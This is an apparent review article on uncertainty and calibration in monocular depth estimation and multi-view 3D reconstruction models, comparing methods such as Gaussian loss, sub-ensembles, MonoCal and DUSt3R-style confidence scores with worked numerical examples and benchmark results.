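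An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting points. Starting Depth Anything V2 from random values would erase what it had already learned, so Landgraf and colleagues used a sub-ensemble, in which one encoder feeds ten depth heads. Only the heads start from random values, and each batch of training images updates just one of them. All ten heads use the same features, so they are likely to share any error from the encoder.

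Test-time augmentation requires no special training. The model processes the original image, its mirror image and an upside-down copy, and the software flips the resulting depth maps back and measures how much they differ. This spread doesn't reveal errors that are the same in all three maps. If the model mistakes a toy car for a real one in all three images, the three depth estimates can be wrong yet agree closely.

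The fifth method, learned confidence, adds a second output but uses it to weight each pixel's loss, as some multi-view reconstruction models do. This output is a score with no unit of length.

Disagreement between a network's sampled predictions can reveal unfamiliar scenes that a learned σ misses. Kendall and Gal trained a depth network on the Make3D dataset and tested it on both Make3D and NYUv2. The average variance learned through the loss was slightly lower on the unfamiliar NYUv2 images than on Make3D (0.461 versus 0.485), while the variance from dropout sampling was higher (4.87 versus 2.78). A network learns σ from its errors during training, so it has no errors from which to learn a larger σ for kinds of scene it has never seen.

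### Accuracy, ranking and running time

Landgraf and colleagues counted a predicted depth as inaccurate if it differed from the ground truth by more than a factor of 1.25. They counted a pixel as uncertain if its predicted uncertainty was above the median for its image. One of their scores, shown below as "errors flagged", is the share of inaccurate pixels that are also uncertain. Since the median threshold marks half the pixels in every image as uncertain, random uncertainty values would flag about 50% of the inaccurate pixels.

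In the journal version, Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2026) added a rank correlation between uncertainty and error. The correlation is 1 if ranking the pixels by uncertainty gives the same order as ranking them by error, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. These are the results for the smallest model on NYUv2.

| Method | Time per image | Root-mean-square error | Accurate pixels | Errors flagged | Rank correlation |
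|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 12.9 ms | 0.340 m | 92.8% | – | – |
| Gaussian loss | 12.9 ms | 0.342 m | 92.4% | 84.6% | 0.37 |
| Learned confidence | 12.9 ms | 0.343 m | 93.0% | 36.9% | −0.05 |
| Sub-ensemble | 36.5 ms | 0.340 m | 92.6% | 70.4% | 0.23 |
| Test-time augmentation | 40.0 ms | 0.399 m | 88.1% | 60.2% | 0.34 |
| Dropout sampling | 128.4 ms | 0.422 m | 86.7% | 69.2% | 0.37 |

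The Gaussian loss flagged the most errors and barely reduced accuracy or added time. With the largest model, it flagged 91.2% of errors. Dropout sampling matched its rank correlation but took ten times as long and made the depth estimates less accurate. Landgraf and colleagues therefore prefer fine-tuning with the Gaussian loss.

The learned confidence method may have ranked uncertainty backwards. Its loss rewards high confidence where errors are small, but the paper describes using the confidence score as the uncertainty. Unless the software inverted the score first, the areas where the model was most confident would be labelled the most uncertain. This would fit the negative correlations on NYUv2 and HOPE, but not the positive ones on Cityscapes.

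The Gaussian loss again had the highest rank correlations on HOPE, between 0.37 and 0.39, but the case for it is weaker on Cityscapes and UseGeo. On Cityscapes it led with the smallest model, at 0.72, but fell to 0.61 and 0.53 with the two larger models, while the sub-ensemble reached 0.73 and 0.70. On UseGeo it flagged only 24% to 29% of errors, far fewer than random values would. Landgraf and colleagues attribute this to the large distances in aerial images, which inflate a loss calculated in metres. Rescaling the depths might help, but they kept the same training settings throughout for a fair comparison. The highest rank correlation for any method on UseGeo was only 0.13.

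They also measured the share of accurate pixels among those with below-median uncertainty. With the Gaussian loss and the largest model, it was 98.0% on both NYUv2 and UseGeo. Selecting the more certain half of the pixels helped on NYUv2, where 95.9% of all pixels were accurate, but not on UseGeo, where 98.0% of all pixels were already accurate.

The median-based scores for Cityscapes and HOPE are harder to interpret. A further score gives the share of pixels that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain. Because half of all pixels are certain, three published figures have to fit together:

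accurate pixels = accurate pixels among the certain − combined score + 50%

For NYUv2 this gives 98.0 − 52.1 + 50 = 95.9%, exactly the published accuracy. But it gives 49.7% for the smallest model on Cityscapes, where the published figure is 66.9%, and 40.1% for the middle-sized model on HOPE, where the published figure is 61.9%. The other methods show similar proportional gaps. These gaps would arise if the calculation had counted pixels without ground truth as inaccurate. In that case, a method could have raised its score on Cityscapes by predicting a large σ in the sky, where there was no error to measure.

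### What a ranking leaves out

Landgraf and colleagues describe some of their results as evidence of good calibration, but all these scores measure ranking and would be the same if every σ were ten times larger, for example 20 cm instead of 2 cm. *Calibrating the Uncertainty of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth without Labels* (2026) tested the size of σ and found it wrong for every estimate it evaluated.

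Using each image's own median uncertainty as the threshold also hides failures that affect a whole image. If every depth in an image is 50% too large, all its pixels are inaccurate and half count as uncertain by definition. Half the errors are therefore flagged, however large or small σ is.

### When the whole scene is the wrong size

Most of the failures that Jiang and colleagues counted were errors in overall scale. When they multiplied each failed depth map by the single factor that brought it closest to the ground truth, 98.3% of them no longer counted as failures. In principle, one known length in the scene would be enough to make this correction.

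A separate σ for each pixel cannot represent such an error properly, because it does not record that the pixels are wrong together. Barbas Laina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalix*, describe the true depth as s × d, where d is the model's output at a pixel and s is a scale factor common to the whole image. They give s a mean of 1 and a standard deviation σ_s. For N pixels on a flat wall at depth Z, facing the camera, the uncertainty of the average depth is then

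σ_average² = σ_pixel² / N + (σ_s × Z)²

Averaging reduces only the first term. The table shows the result for a wall 5 m away, with σ_pixel = 0.2 m and a scale uncertainty of 10%. The middle column shows what software would calculate if it used the correct total σ at each pixel but treated the errors as independent.

| Pixels averaged | σ assuming independent errors | Actual σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 m | 0.54 m |
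| 100 | 0.054 m | 0.50 m |
| 10,000 | 0.0054 m | 0.50 m |

Every pixel's σ is calibrated in this example, but treating the pixels' errors as independent makes the average of 10,000 pixels appear nearly a hundred times more certain than it is. The same assumption overstates the uncertainty in the gap between two objects. If one box is 5 m away and another 5.5 m, it gives the half-metre gap an uncertainty of 0.8 m. The actual figure is about 0.29 m, because a scale error moves both boxes in the same direction.

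Dropout sampling and ensembles produce several depth maps of the same scene. Keeping those maps separate could preserve some information about how errors at different pixels are related. For example, the software could average a wall's depth within each map and then compare the averages. If one map shows the whole room as larger than another does, their averages will differ no matter how many pixels the wall covers. Reducing the maps to one variance per pixel discards the relationship between errors. Even the full set of maps would not reveal a scale error that they all shared.

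Scalix outputs the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Barbas Laina and colleagues added two small networks to an existing metric depth model, one to estimate σ for each pixel and the other to estimate a single σ_s for the image. Their mapping software treats each frame's scale as an unknown and adjusts it until points seen in several frames line up. On 11 KITTI driving sequences, the average error in the camera's path was 7.2 m, compared with 58.0 m when they fixed the scale at 1. Almost all of that difference comes from one sequence, where the error with fixed scale was 576 m. Without that sequence, the averages are 5.8 m with adjusted scale and 6.3 m with fixed scale. These figures measure errors in the path, so they do not show whether σ_s matches the actual scale errors.

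### A range of scales from a caption

Words can help with scale, because "a toy car on a desk" suggests much shorter distances than "a car on a street". Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Prior, Vision as Calibration*, use a caption to narrow down the possible scales before choosing one from the image. They start with a relative depth model that outputs a number Y for each pixel, larger for nearer points, and convert it to metres with

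depth = 1 / (αY + β)

The scale α and shift β are the same for every pixel in an image. LLaVA, a model that describes images in words, generates a caption. A small network takes an encoding of the caption and outputs a range for each parameter, given as a centre and a radius. A second small network uses features of the image to set a position within the range, from −1 at the bottom to 1 at the top.

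As a simplified example, suppose β is zero and the caption "an office with a desk and a chair" gives a range for α from 0.25 to 0.5. If Y is 1 at the chair and 0.5 at the back wall, the chair is between 2 and 4 m away and the wall between 4 and 8 m. The image network might select α = 0.4, which puts the chair at 2.5 m and the wall at 5 m. No value of α puts the chair at 2 m and the wall at 8 m, so the range represents a scale error shared by the whole scene.

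For each training image, Zhan and colleagues calculated the α and β that best fitted the true depths. The training loss penalises ranges that leave out these values, as well as wide ranges. They chose the weight of the width penalty by trying several values on validation images. A different weight would have produced wider or narrower ranges, so the range has no stated probability of containing the right scale, and they do not measure how often it does.

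They measure the accuracy of the final depth map instead. The table gives results on NYUv2 with a small version of Depth Anything.

| Source of scale and shift | Pixels within a factor of 1.25 | Average relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 74.9% | 16.9% |
| Caption only | 77.5% | 14.7% |
| Range from caption, choice from image | 78.1% | 14.4% |
| Best fit to the true depths | 96.5% | 5.8% |

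The range improved only slightly on the caption alone, and the last row shows how much error remained in the scale and shift. The range had a larger advantage on SUN-RGBD, an indoor dataset that Zhan and colleagues had not used for training. Its average relative error there was 21.3%, compared with 23.8% for the caption alone and 27.9% for the image alone.

The wording of the caption also affects the result. Across 15 captions of the same image, the chosen scale had a standard deviation of about 5%, compared with about 8% for a method that used only the caption. This spread measures only sensitivity to wording, and all 15 captions could still suggest the wrong scale. LLaVA works from the same pixels as the depth model, so it may describe a miniature car as "a red car on a road". The range may then exclude the true scale, and the image network cannot choose a value outside the range.

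Zhan and colleagues use the range only to produce a single depth map. In the office example, a robot would receive a distance of 2.5 m to the chair, but not the range of 2 to 4 m used to estimate it.

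## Testing whether the error bars are the right size

The scores in the Depth Anything comparison could show which pixels were less certain than others, but not whether any σ was the right size. Kim and Huang checked the size directly in *Calibrating the Uncertainty of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth without Labels*, using KITTI to test networks that learn depth from ordinary pictures. They also proposed a correction called MonoCal.

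### Learning depth without depth labels

Ground truth for street scenes usually comes from a laser scanner, which is expensive and, according to Liu and colleagues, covers about 5% of the pixels in a KITTI image. Self-supervised training instead uses a second picture of the same scene, taken either by the other camera of a stereo pair or a moment earlier or later in a video.

The network takes one picture and estimates a depth for every pixel. From these depths and the position of the second camera, software calculates where each point should appear in the second picture and copies the colour there, rebuilding the first picture from pieces of the second. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the rebuilt picture and the real one, called the photometric error. Once trained, the network needs only one picture to estimate depth.

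In the earlier stereo example, a red post 10 m away shifts by 50 pixels between the two pictures. If the network puts the post at 12.5 m, the software compares it with a point only 40 pixels away, which is grey road, and the mismatch pushes the estimate back towards 10 m. On a wide grey wall, both shifts lead to the same grey, so the wrong depth produces no mismatch to correct it. Godard, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018), in *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*, note that a very large number of wrong depths can rebuild a view correctly. Their network, Monodepth2, is the starting point for several of the methods below.

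### A σ learned from colours

The Gaussian loss needs true depths, which self-supervised training doesn't have. One substitute gives the network an extra output u for each pixel and trains it with

L = F / u + log u

where F is the photometric error. The loss is lowest when u equals the typical photometric error, so u measures mismatches in colour. A car bonnet that catches the sun in one picture but not the other gets a large u even if its depth is exactly right. The grey wall gets a small u even if its depth is badly wrong. Poggi, Aleotti and colleagues (2020), in *On the uncertainty of self-supervised monocular depth estimation*, call this kind of supervision indirect, because the network outputs depths but the loss compares images.

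In *MonoProb*, Marsal, Chabot and colleagues (2023) wanted σ to give the expected depth error in metres. Their network, also called MonoProb, outputs a depth μ and a fraction α between 0 and 1, and σ is α × μ. During training, the software picks nine depths around μ, spaced more widely when σ is larger. It rebuilds the picture with each depth and compares a weighted average of the nine rebuilt pictures with the real one. Where the network can't determine the depth, a blend of nine colours may be closer to the real colour than one wrong colour, so a larger σ can lower the loss.

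This connects σ to depth, but the loss still measures only colours and has no term that compares σ with an error in metres. If blending works best when σ is half the real error, training will converge on that value.

### A score that ignores size

Researchers usually score these uncertainties with the area under the sparsification error, or AUSE. *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow* (2018) introduced it for software that tracks how pixels move between video frames, and *Probabilistic Pyramidal Optical Flow via Iterated Extended Kalman Filtering over Image Resolutions* (2026) still treats it as the standard measure. To calculate AUSE, software removes the pixels with the largest σ a few at a time and records the average error of those that remain. Here is an example with a five-pixel image.

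| Pixel | Error | σ | Doubled σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 m | 0.10 m | 0.20 m |
| B | 0.2 m | 0.15 m | 0.30 m |
| C | 0.3 m | 0.40 m | 0.80 m |
| D | 0.6 m | 0.30 m | 0.60 m |
| E | 1.8 m | 0.80 m | 1.60 m |

Removing the largest σ first takes out E, then C, D and B. The best possible order, called the oracle, removes the largest errors first, so it takes out D before C.

| Pixels left | Average error, largest σ removed first | Average error, oracle | Difference |
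|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 m | 0.60 m | 0 |
| 4 | 0.30 m | 0.30 m | 0 |
| 3 | 0.30 m | 0.20 m | 0.10 m |
| 2 | 0.15 m | 0.15 m | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 m | 0.10 m | 0 |

The second column is the sparsification curve, and AUSE is the area under the differences in the last column. Each pixel is a fifth of the image, so the area is 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02 m. A perfect ranking would score zero. Doubling every σ doesn't change the order in which pixels are removed, so AUSE stays at 0.02 m.

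Ranking can even improve while calibration gets worse. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2019), in *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, tested networks that filled in the gaps between laser measurements. With more samples, AUSE, which measures ranking, improved similarly for ensembles and dropout sampling. Calibration, measured by coverage, improved for ensembles but steadily worsened for dropout.

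AUSE still shows how well the uncertainties rank the errors. Poggi and colleagues used it on KITTI and also compared each sparsification curve with the flat curve expected from random ordering. When they trained on video, an ensemble of eight networks did worse than random at removing large errors, as measured by root-mean-square error. The same kind of ensemble did better than random after training on stereo pairs. They attribute the difference to scale, which video from one camera doesn't reveal. If each network learns a different scale, their disagreement partly reflects that difference.

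### Two ways to calculate the error ratio

Kim and Huang calculate the error ratio for a set of pixels in two ways, where e is the error at a pixel:

r_med = median(e / σ) / 0.6745

r_rms = √(mean of e²) / √(mean of σ²)

Half of all Gaussian errors are smaller than 0.6745σ, so dividing the median by 0.6745 gives a ratio of 1 when the errors are Gaussian and σ is calibrated. In the five-pixel image, the values of e/σ from A to E are 1, 1.33, 0.75, 2 and 2.25. Their median is 1.33, so r_med is 1.98. The root-mean-square error is 0.865 m and the root-mean-square σ is 0.430 m, so r_rms is 2.01. By both measures, the errors are about twice as large as σ implies. Doubling σ lowers the ratios to 0.99 and 1.01 but leaves AUSE unchanged.

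The two ratios can also differ greatly. If the error at pixel E were 18 m instead of 1.8 m, r_med would still be 1.98, but r_rms would rise to 19. This is because a few extreme pixels can dominate the root mean square, while the median still describes a typical pixel.

### Right on average, wrong at every distance

The ratio can average 1 even when individual values of σ are wrong, because values that are too large can cancel out others that are too small. Pernot (2023), in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore asks for two further properties. Consistency means that σ is the right size across its whole range, from confident predictions to uncertain ones. Adaptivity means that σ is the right size for every kind of input, such as near and far pixels.

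Consistency doesn't guarantee adaptivity. In this invented example, the four groups contain equal numbers of pixels, and the errors are root-mean-square values.

| Stated σ | Error of near pixels | Error of far pixels | Error ratio, near and far together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.2 m | 1.4 m | 1 |
| 2 m | 0.4 m | 2.8 m | 1 |

The ratio is 1 overall and at each level of σ, but it is 0.2 for near pixels and 1.4 for far ones, so σ is wrong at both distances. Pernot found a milder case in predicted energies for 13,885 molecules, where the uncertainties were about right on average but probably too large for lighter molecules and slightly too small for heavier ones.

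The expected normalised calibration error, or ENCE, turns this kind of check into a score. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, sort predictions by σ, divide them into bins and calculate an error ratio for each. Then

ENCE = average over the bins of |r − 1|

An ENCE of 0.3 means the ratio in a bin is typically 0.3 away from 1. In the example above, ENCE is 0 with bins based on σ and 0.6 with bins based on distance. A constant σ can also score 0 if it is right on average, so Levi and colleagues recommend also reporting how much σ varies.

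Kim and Huang use 20 bins with equal numbers of pixels. For distance, they first multiply σ by the constant that gives the lowest score, so the result measures only the unevenness that rescaling by a constant can't remove.

### How far off the uncertainties were

Kim and Huang examined 17 uncertainty estimates on KITTI, most from self-supervised networks and a few from systems trained with depth labels. All were miscalibrated. Their error ratios ranged from about 0.6, where σ is too large, to 6, where σ is six times too small.

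MonoProb's errors were 1.94 times its stated uncertainty (σ) by the median ratio and 1.65 times by the root-mean-square ratio. In the nearest range, which starts about 4 m from the car, the median ratio was over three, so a stated σ of 0.2 m there should be more than 0.6 m. σ was most understated at the pixels where it was smallest, because the error rose only 5.5-fold when σ rose tenfold.

Errors of this size in σ matter when software combines measurements. The usual method weights each measurement by 1/σ², so one whose σ is too small by a factor of 1.94 gets nearly four times the weight it should. A factor of three gives it nine times the weight.

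These figures leave out errors in overall scale. As is standard for self-supervised networks, Kim and Huang multiplied each depth map by the factor that made its median match the laser's, and multiplied σ by the same factor. A car without a laser scanner would have to get that factor from another source, and any error in it would add to the errors measured here.

Marsal and colleagues knew that AUSE doesn't measure whether σ is the right size and had proposed scores of their own. One is the average gap between σ and the actual error, as a share of the true depth. Half of Gaussian errors are smaller than 0.67 times the correct σ, so the average gap is smallest when σ is about two thirds of its correct size. Moderately overconfident estimates can therefore score better than correct ones. MonoProb scored 0.067, and using ground truth to correct its average error ratio worsened the score to 0.088.

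### Multiplying σ by a constant

If σ is about half the size it should be, the obvious fix is to double it. Levi and colleagues fit a constant multiplier for σ on data held out from training. They explain that a network can learn a small σ because its errors on training data are small, then predict a similarly small σ on new data, where its errors are larger. Their method needs ground truth, which self-supervised training is meant to avoid.

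Kim and Huang use stereo pairs instead. A standard matching program calculates a depth for each pixel from the two views, and they rescale this depth map so that its median equals the network's. To get the constant, they divide the difference between the two depths by σ at each pixel, take the median and divide it by 0.6745. The depth estimates stay the same, and the network still needs only one picture when it is used.

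The method works despite errors in the stereo depths, as long as the typical difference between the network's depths and the stereo depths is about as large as the network's typical error. This held well on KITTI, where the constant calculated from stereo depths was within a factor of 1.08 of the one calculated from laser depths for 16 of the 17 estimates. The exception was a network trained indoors.

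Kim and Huang calculated the constants on half of KITTI's 652 test images and tested them on the other half, which came from different drives. The stereo constant roughly doubled MonoProb's σ and lowered its median ratio from 1.94 to 0.96. The laser constant, 2.15, lowered it to 0.90. Neither gave exactly 1, because the best constant differed between the two sets of drives. The method can also shrink a σ that is too large, as it did for one of the systems trained with labels, where the ratio rose from 0.66 to 0.99.

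A constant from one dataset may not suit another. nuScenes has no stereo pairs, and when Kim and Huang applied the KITTI constant there, MonoProb's ratio was 1.4. Argoverse 1 and DrivingStereo do have stereo pairs, but the new stereo constants agreed less closely with the laser constants there than on KITTI. Poorer stereo matching is a likely reason, since the matching program makes three times as many errors on DrivingStereo as on KITTI.

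### Retraining σ on disagreement

Multiplying by one constant can't correct a σ that is too small by a factor of three nearby and by a factor of less than two elsewhere. Doubling σ leaves it too small for near pixels, and tripling it makes it too large at middle distances. Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, use a power law to correct a similar unevenness across confidence levels, but they fit it to ground truth.

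Kim and Huang look for the missing information in a second self-supervised network, MonoViT, which has a different architecture. Where the two networks give different depths, at least one must be wrong. They train a new copy of MonoProb that learns its depths from the original. They train its σ with an additional Gaussian loss that uses the difference from MonoViT's depth in place of the error. This loss can change σ but not the depths. Training takes about 3.7 hours on one graphics card, and the finished system doesn't need MonoViT.

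Disagreement between the two networks shows where errors are likely but not how large they are. The networks agree with each other more closely than either agrees with the laser measurements, so the retrained σ was at first even further from the right size than MonoProb's. Kim and Huang therefore measure a new stereo constant after retraining. MonoCal combines the retraining with the new constant. In the table, both ENCE rows use the median ratio.

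| | MonoProb | With laser constant | With stereo constant | MonoCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median error ratio | 1.94 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Root-mean-square error ratio | 1.65 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| ENCE across levels of σ | 1.07 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| ENCE across distance, after the best constant | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| AUSE | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| Average relative depth error | 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.1% |

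After retraining, the ratio in the nearest range fell from over three to 0.96, and a tenfold rise in σ corresponded to a roughly ninefold rise in error. The retrained σ was also more consistent than one that Kim and Huang trained on laser depths, which had an ENCE of 0.18 across levels of σ.

Retraining, rather than disagreement, could account for a little under half of the improvement across levels of σ and about two thirds of the improvement across distance. Marsal and colleagues had already released a version of MonoProb retrained on its own output, and with a stereo constant it scored 0.20 across levels of σ and 0.10 across distance.

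Kim and Huang also tried to avoid retraining by using a separate constant for each of the 20 levels of σ. This reduced the ENCE across levels to 0.06, slightly better than MonoCal's, but the ENCE across distance was 0.14, so MonoProb was consistent but still not adaptive.

### How well the repair holds up

After the full repair, the median ratio is 0.96 but the root-mean-square ratio is 0.70. By the root-mean-square ratio, MonoProb's σ was too small before the repair and is now about 1.4 times too large. Multiplying σ by a constant can't bring both ratios to 1, because shrinking σ until the root-mean-square ratio reached 1 would raise the median ratio to about 1.4.

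A few huge errors can't explain the gap, since they would push the root-mean-square ratio up. The likely cause is σ itself, because the ratio gives most weight to the pixels with the largest σ, and a value of 0.70 suggests that the errors at these pixels are smaller than predicted. This is safer for braking than the original fault, but it wastes information in mapping, where a σ 1.4 times too large halves a measurement's weight. The retrained MonoProb without the disagreement step scored 0.15 on a version of ENCE based on root-mean-square ratios, better than MonoCal's 0.21.

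The benefit over each network's own σ, multiplied by a constant fitted to ground truth, also varies between networks and datasets. For Argoverse 1 and DrivingStereo, Kim and Huang used the σ trained on KITTI and measured only a new stereo constant.

| Network or dataset | ENCE across levels of σ, before and after | ENCE across distance, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MonoProb | 0.30 → 0.08 | 0.19 → 0.05 |
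| Monodepth2 | 0.23 → 0.12 | 0.10 → 0.06 |
| Lite-Mono | 0.16 → 0.08 | 0.10 → 0.05 |
| MonoViT | 0.09 → 0.07 | 0.07 → 0.07 |
| Argoverse 1 | 0.32 → 0.17 | 0.28 → 0.20 |
| DrivingStereo | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.13 → 0.05 |

MonoViT had little to gain because its σ was already fairly even. For Monodepth2, Lite-Mono and MonoViT, retraining also made σ slightly worse at ranking pixels by error, raising AUSE by 2% to 9%. On DrivingStereo, the ratio at a given level of σ still typically differed from 1 by 0.36, so a system designed around the KITTI figures would be relying on a σ much less accurate than it was on KITTI.

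### When both networks are wrong

MonoProb and MonoViT, like the networks in an ensemble, can agree and still be wrong, and self-supervised training encourages some shared mistakes. Suppose the camera car follows another car at the same speed. The car in front keeps the same size and position from frame to frame, as a very distant object would. A network can therefore rebuild each frame perfectly by placing the car at infinity, and Godard and colleagues show depth maps with holes of infinite depth where moving cars should be. *Unsupervised Monocular Depth Perception* (2021) reports that the photometric error for such cars can look entirely normal.

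Monodepth2 avoids most of these holes by ignoring pixels that don't change between frames during training, and MonoProb inherits this fix. Shiny surfaces cause another error of this kind, because a reflection shifts between views as if it lay behind the surface. *Intrinsic Image Decomposition for Robust Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation on Reflective Surfaces* (2025) corrected for reflections in three self-supervised networks and improved their depth estimates, which suggests that all three had made similar errors.

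If MonoProb and MonoViT both placed the car in front too far away, the new network would learn from their agreement to predict a small σ for cars in that position. A stereo pair would show the true distance, but MonoCal uses stereo only to find the median ratio over all the pixels in 326 images. The car covers few of those pixels, so the median would hardly change.

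## Confidence scores in seven 3D reconstruction models

The networks in the KITTI comparison output a number meant as an uncertainty. A newer family of models outputs a confidence score originally meant to protect training from bad labels, but other software now uses it as an uncertainty. Deng and colleagues tested whether the scores from seven of these models can serve as an uncertainty.

The models take two or more photographs of a scene and output a 3D point for every pixel, with all the points in one coordinate system. They don't need the cameras' positions or focal lengths. *DUSt3R* (Wang, Leroy and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach for pairs of photographs, with an extra step to merge the results when there are more than two photographs. Later models such as VGGT process many photographs at once. *VGGT* (2025) reports a time of 0.2 seconds for a scene with ten photographs, compared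 with about 10 seconds for DUSt3R and its successor MASt3R.

Each 3D point has a confidence C, which is always greater than 1. Wang and colleagues added it because some pixels, such as those showing sky or see-through objects, have no well-defined 3D point. *Fast3R* (2025), which describes a related model, adds that the laser scans used as ground truth are often wrong for glass and thin structures. A low C reduces the influence of such pixels on training.

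### Filters and weights

DUSt3R's own software drops pairs of photographs with a low average confidence, because they probably show different parts of the scene. When it merges the remaining pairs, it multiplies each point's misfit by the point's confidence, C, so a point with C = 10 counts five times as much as one with C = 2.

Several other programs delete every point whose confidence is below a fixed threshold. Hillemann, Langendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quality of VGGT*, recommend a threshold of 2 after testing VGGT on 15 scenes of small objects from the DTU dataset. For the 3D points that VGGT outputs directly, the best threshold averaged 1.9 and ranged from 1.2 to 3.5 across scenes. They also argue for the threshold on theoretical grounds, because the network calculates confidence C as 1 + e^x, and they regard a negative x, which makes C less than 2, as a meaningless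 weight. However, the weight in DUSt3R's loss is C, which is always positive, so the measurements support the threshold better than the theory does.

Even after this filtering, the confidence did not separate good points from bad ones very well. Hillemann and colleagues' average scores imply that about 76% of the remaining points were within 1 mm of the true surface, compared with 81% of the more confident half. VGGT can also produce points from its depth maps and estimated camera positions, and for those points the figures were about 44% and 49%. The researchers suspect that the depth confidence is misleading because VGGT gives no uncertainty estimate for the camera positions, and an error in a camera's position shifts all of that camera's points.

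*MP-SfM* (Pataki, Sarlin and colleagues, 2025) combines matching between photographs with depth estimates from single images. It weights each estimated depth by 1/σ², so it needs an actual standard deviation, σ. It can take the depths and their uncertainties from several models, including MASt3R. Pataki, Sarlin and colleagues calibrate the uncertainties by multiplying them by a constant tuned on another dataset.

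### From a weight to an expected error

The training loss for a pixel with confidence C and error e is

L = C × e − α × log C

The error e is the distance between the predicted and true 3D points, and α is a positive constant that the developers choose before training. A low C reduces the first term, and a high C reduces the second. Setting the derivative with respect to C to zero gives

e − α / C = 0, so C = α / e

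The network has to predict C from the image, so it assigns the same C to pixels that it cannot distinguish, even if their errors differ. Since L is proportional to e apart from the log term, the average loss for such a group depends only on the group's mean error. It is lowest when

C = α / mean error

Turned around, α/C is the mean error to expect at a pixel with confidence C.

Suppose α = 0.2 and four indistinguishable pixels have errors of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.05, with a mean of 0.025. The table gives the average loss for three values of C.

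| C | α/C | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | −0.177 |
| 8 | 0.025 | −0.216 |
| 16 | 0.0125 | −0.155 |

The loss is lowest at C = 8, where α/C equals the mean error, not the standard deviation. Apart from constants, this is the loss F/u + log u from the previous section, with u = α/C and a 3D distance instead of a colour difference.

The errors in the example have no unit because training divides the coordinates by the average distance of the scene's points from the first camera. If that distance is 4 m, an error of 0.025 is 10 cm. A threshold of C = 2 then keeps points with an expected error below 40 cm. In a street scene where the average distance is 40 m, the same threshold keeps points with an expected error below 4 m.

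The score can also represent only a limited amount of uncertainty. C is always greater than 1, so the expected error it implies, α/C, is always less than α. In the 4 m room, that expected error is always below 80 cm, even for pixels whose errors average 2 m.

### Training conditions built into the number

At best, α/C gives the mean error measured in training. That mean depends on the target used as the correct answer, how the software normalized the coordinates, and which images the average included. If any of these changes, the same value of α/C can be wrong.

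The training target affects what StreamVGGT's confidence scores measure. StreamVGGT's developers trained it to match the output of another model, its teacher. Deng and colleagues found that α/C was about right for errors measured against the teacher's output. Errors measured against the ground truth were 2.2 times as large as α/C indicated, because the scores don't account for the teacher's mistakes.

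Normalization determines whether the error e includes a mistake in overall size. DUSt3R divides the predicted points by their own average distance and the true points by theirs. If its only mistake is making a whole room 25% too large, the division removes that mistake and e is zero. Leroy, Cabon and Revaud (2024), in *Grounding Image Matching in 3D with MASt3R*, wanted distances in metres, so for training data in metres they divided both sets of points by the true average distance. A point at the average distance in the oversized room then has an error of 0.25. They kept DUSt3R's method for other data, so MASt3R learned a single confidence output from some errors that include overall size and some that don't.

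*MASt3R-SLAM* (2024), which describes a mapping system built on MASt3R, reports that scale is often a large source of inconsistency between MASt3R's predictions. Deng and colleagues measured this effect using ScanNet, a dataset of indoor scenes. At MASt3R's four highest confidence levels, errors were 2.5 to 5.9 times α/C with size errors included and 1.1 to 2.1 times α/C with them excluded. They attribute 55% to 64% of the overconfidence at these levels to normalization.

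New images alone can make α/C a poor estimate of a model's error. The errors of St4RTrack, another of the seven models, were 0.98 times α/C on scenes used in training and 6.05 times α/C on unseen scenes from the same datasets.

### What the audit measured

Deng and colleagues ran the released models unchanged on eight-frame clips from 13 datasets that included rooms, streets, single objects and computer-generated films. Six of the models output geometry in two forms, each with its own confidence. Every combination of model, dataset and output gives 168 settings, with about 28 billion pixels in total. Where the developers had published the details, the researchers used the same target as in training. The researchers also kept the training normalization, except that they always counted size errors for MASt3R and CUT3R.

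For each setting, they sorted the pixels into 14 bins by confidence and calculated each bin's error ratio, here the mean of e divided by α/C. To judge whether a bin's ratio could be due to chance, they resampled whole scenes instead of pixels, since pixels from one scene tend to be wrong together. A bin failed as overconfident if the resulting interval lay entirely above 1.10, and as underconfident if it lay entirely below 0.90.

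Deng and colleagues also tested coverage, which is how often a sphere around each predicted point contains the true point. If errors follow an exponential distribution with mean α/C, a sphere with a radius of 2.3 × α/C contains the true point 90% of the time. Real errors can have a different distribution, so the team fitted its shape on half the scenes and measured coverage on the other half.

The table gives medians over the settings for each model. VGGT has no coverage figure because its α is unknown, and its error ratios are based on an assumed default value.

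| Model | Rank correlation within images | Error ratio, lowest confidence | Error ratio, highest confidence | Coverage at a nominal 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSt3R | 0.49 | 1.26 | 3.22 | 71% |
| MonST3R | 0.47 | 1.67 | 3.19 | 50% |
| MASt3R | 0.39 | 2.14 | 15.24 | 29% |
| CUT3R | 0.45 | 1.99 | 7.62 | 40% |
| St4RTrack | 0.31 | 2.31 | 6.08 | 40% |
| StreamVGGT, against its teacher | 0.43 | 1.26 | 1.01 | 90% |
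| VGGT | 0.21 | 0.69 | 3.67 | – |

The models' confidence scores ranked errors moderately well. The median rank correlation within images was 0.43, and the median was at least 0.10 in 166 of the 168 settings. But in half the settings, the ranking was backwards on more than 8% of the images, and in the worst setting it was backwards on 44%.

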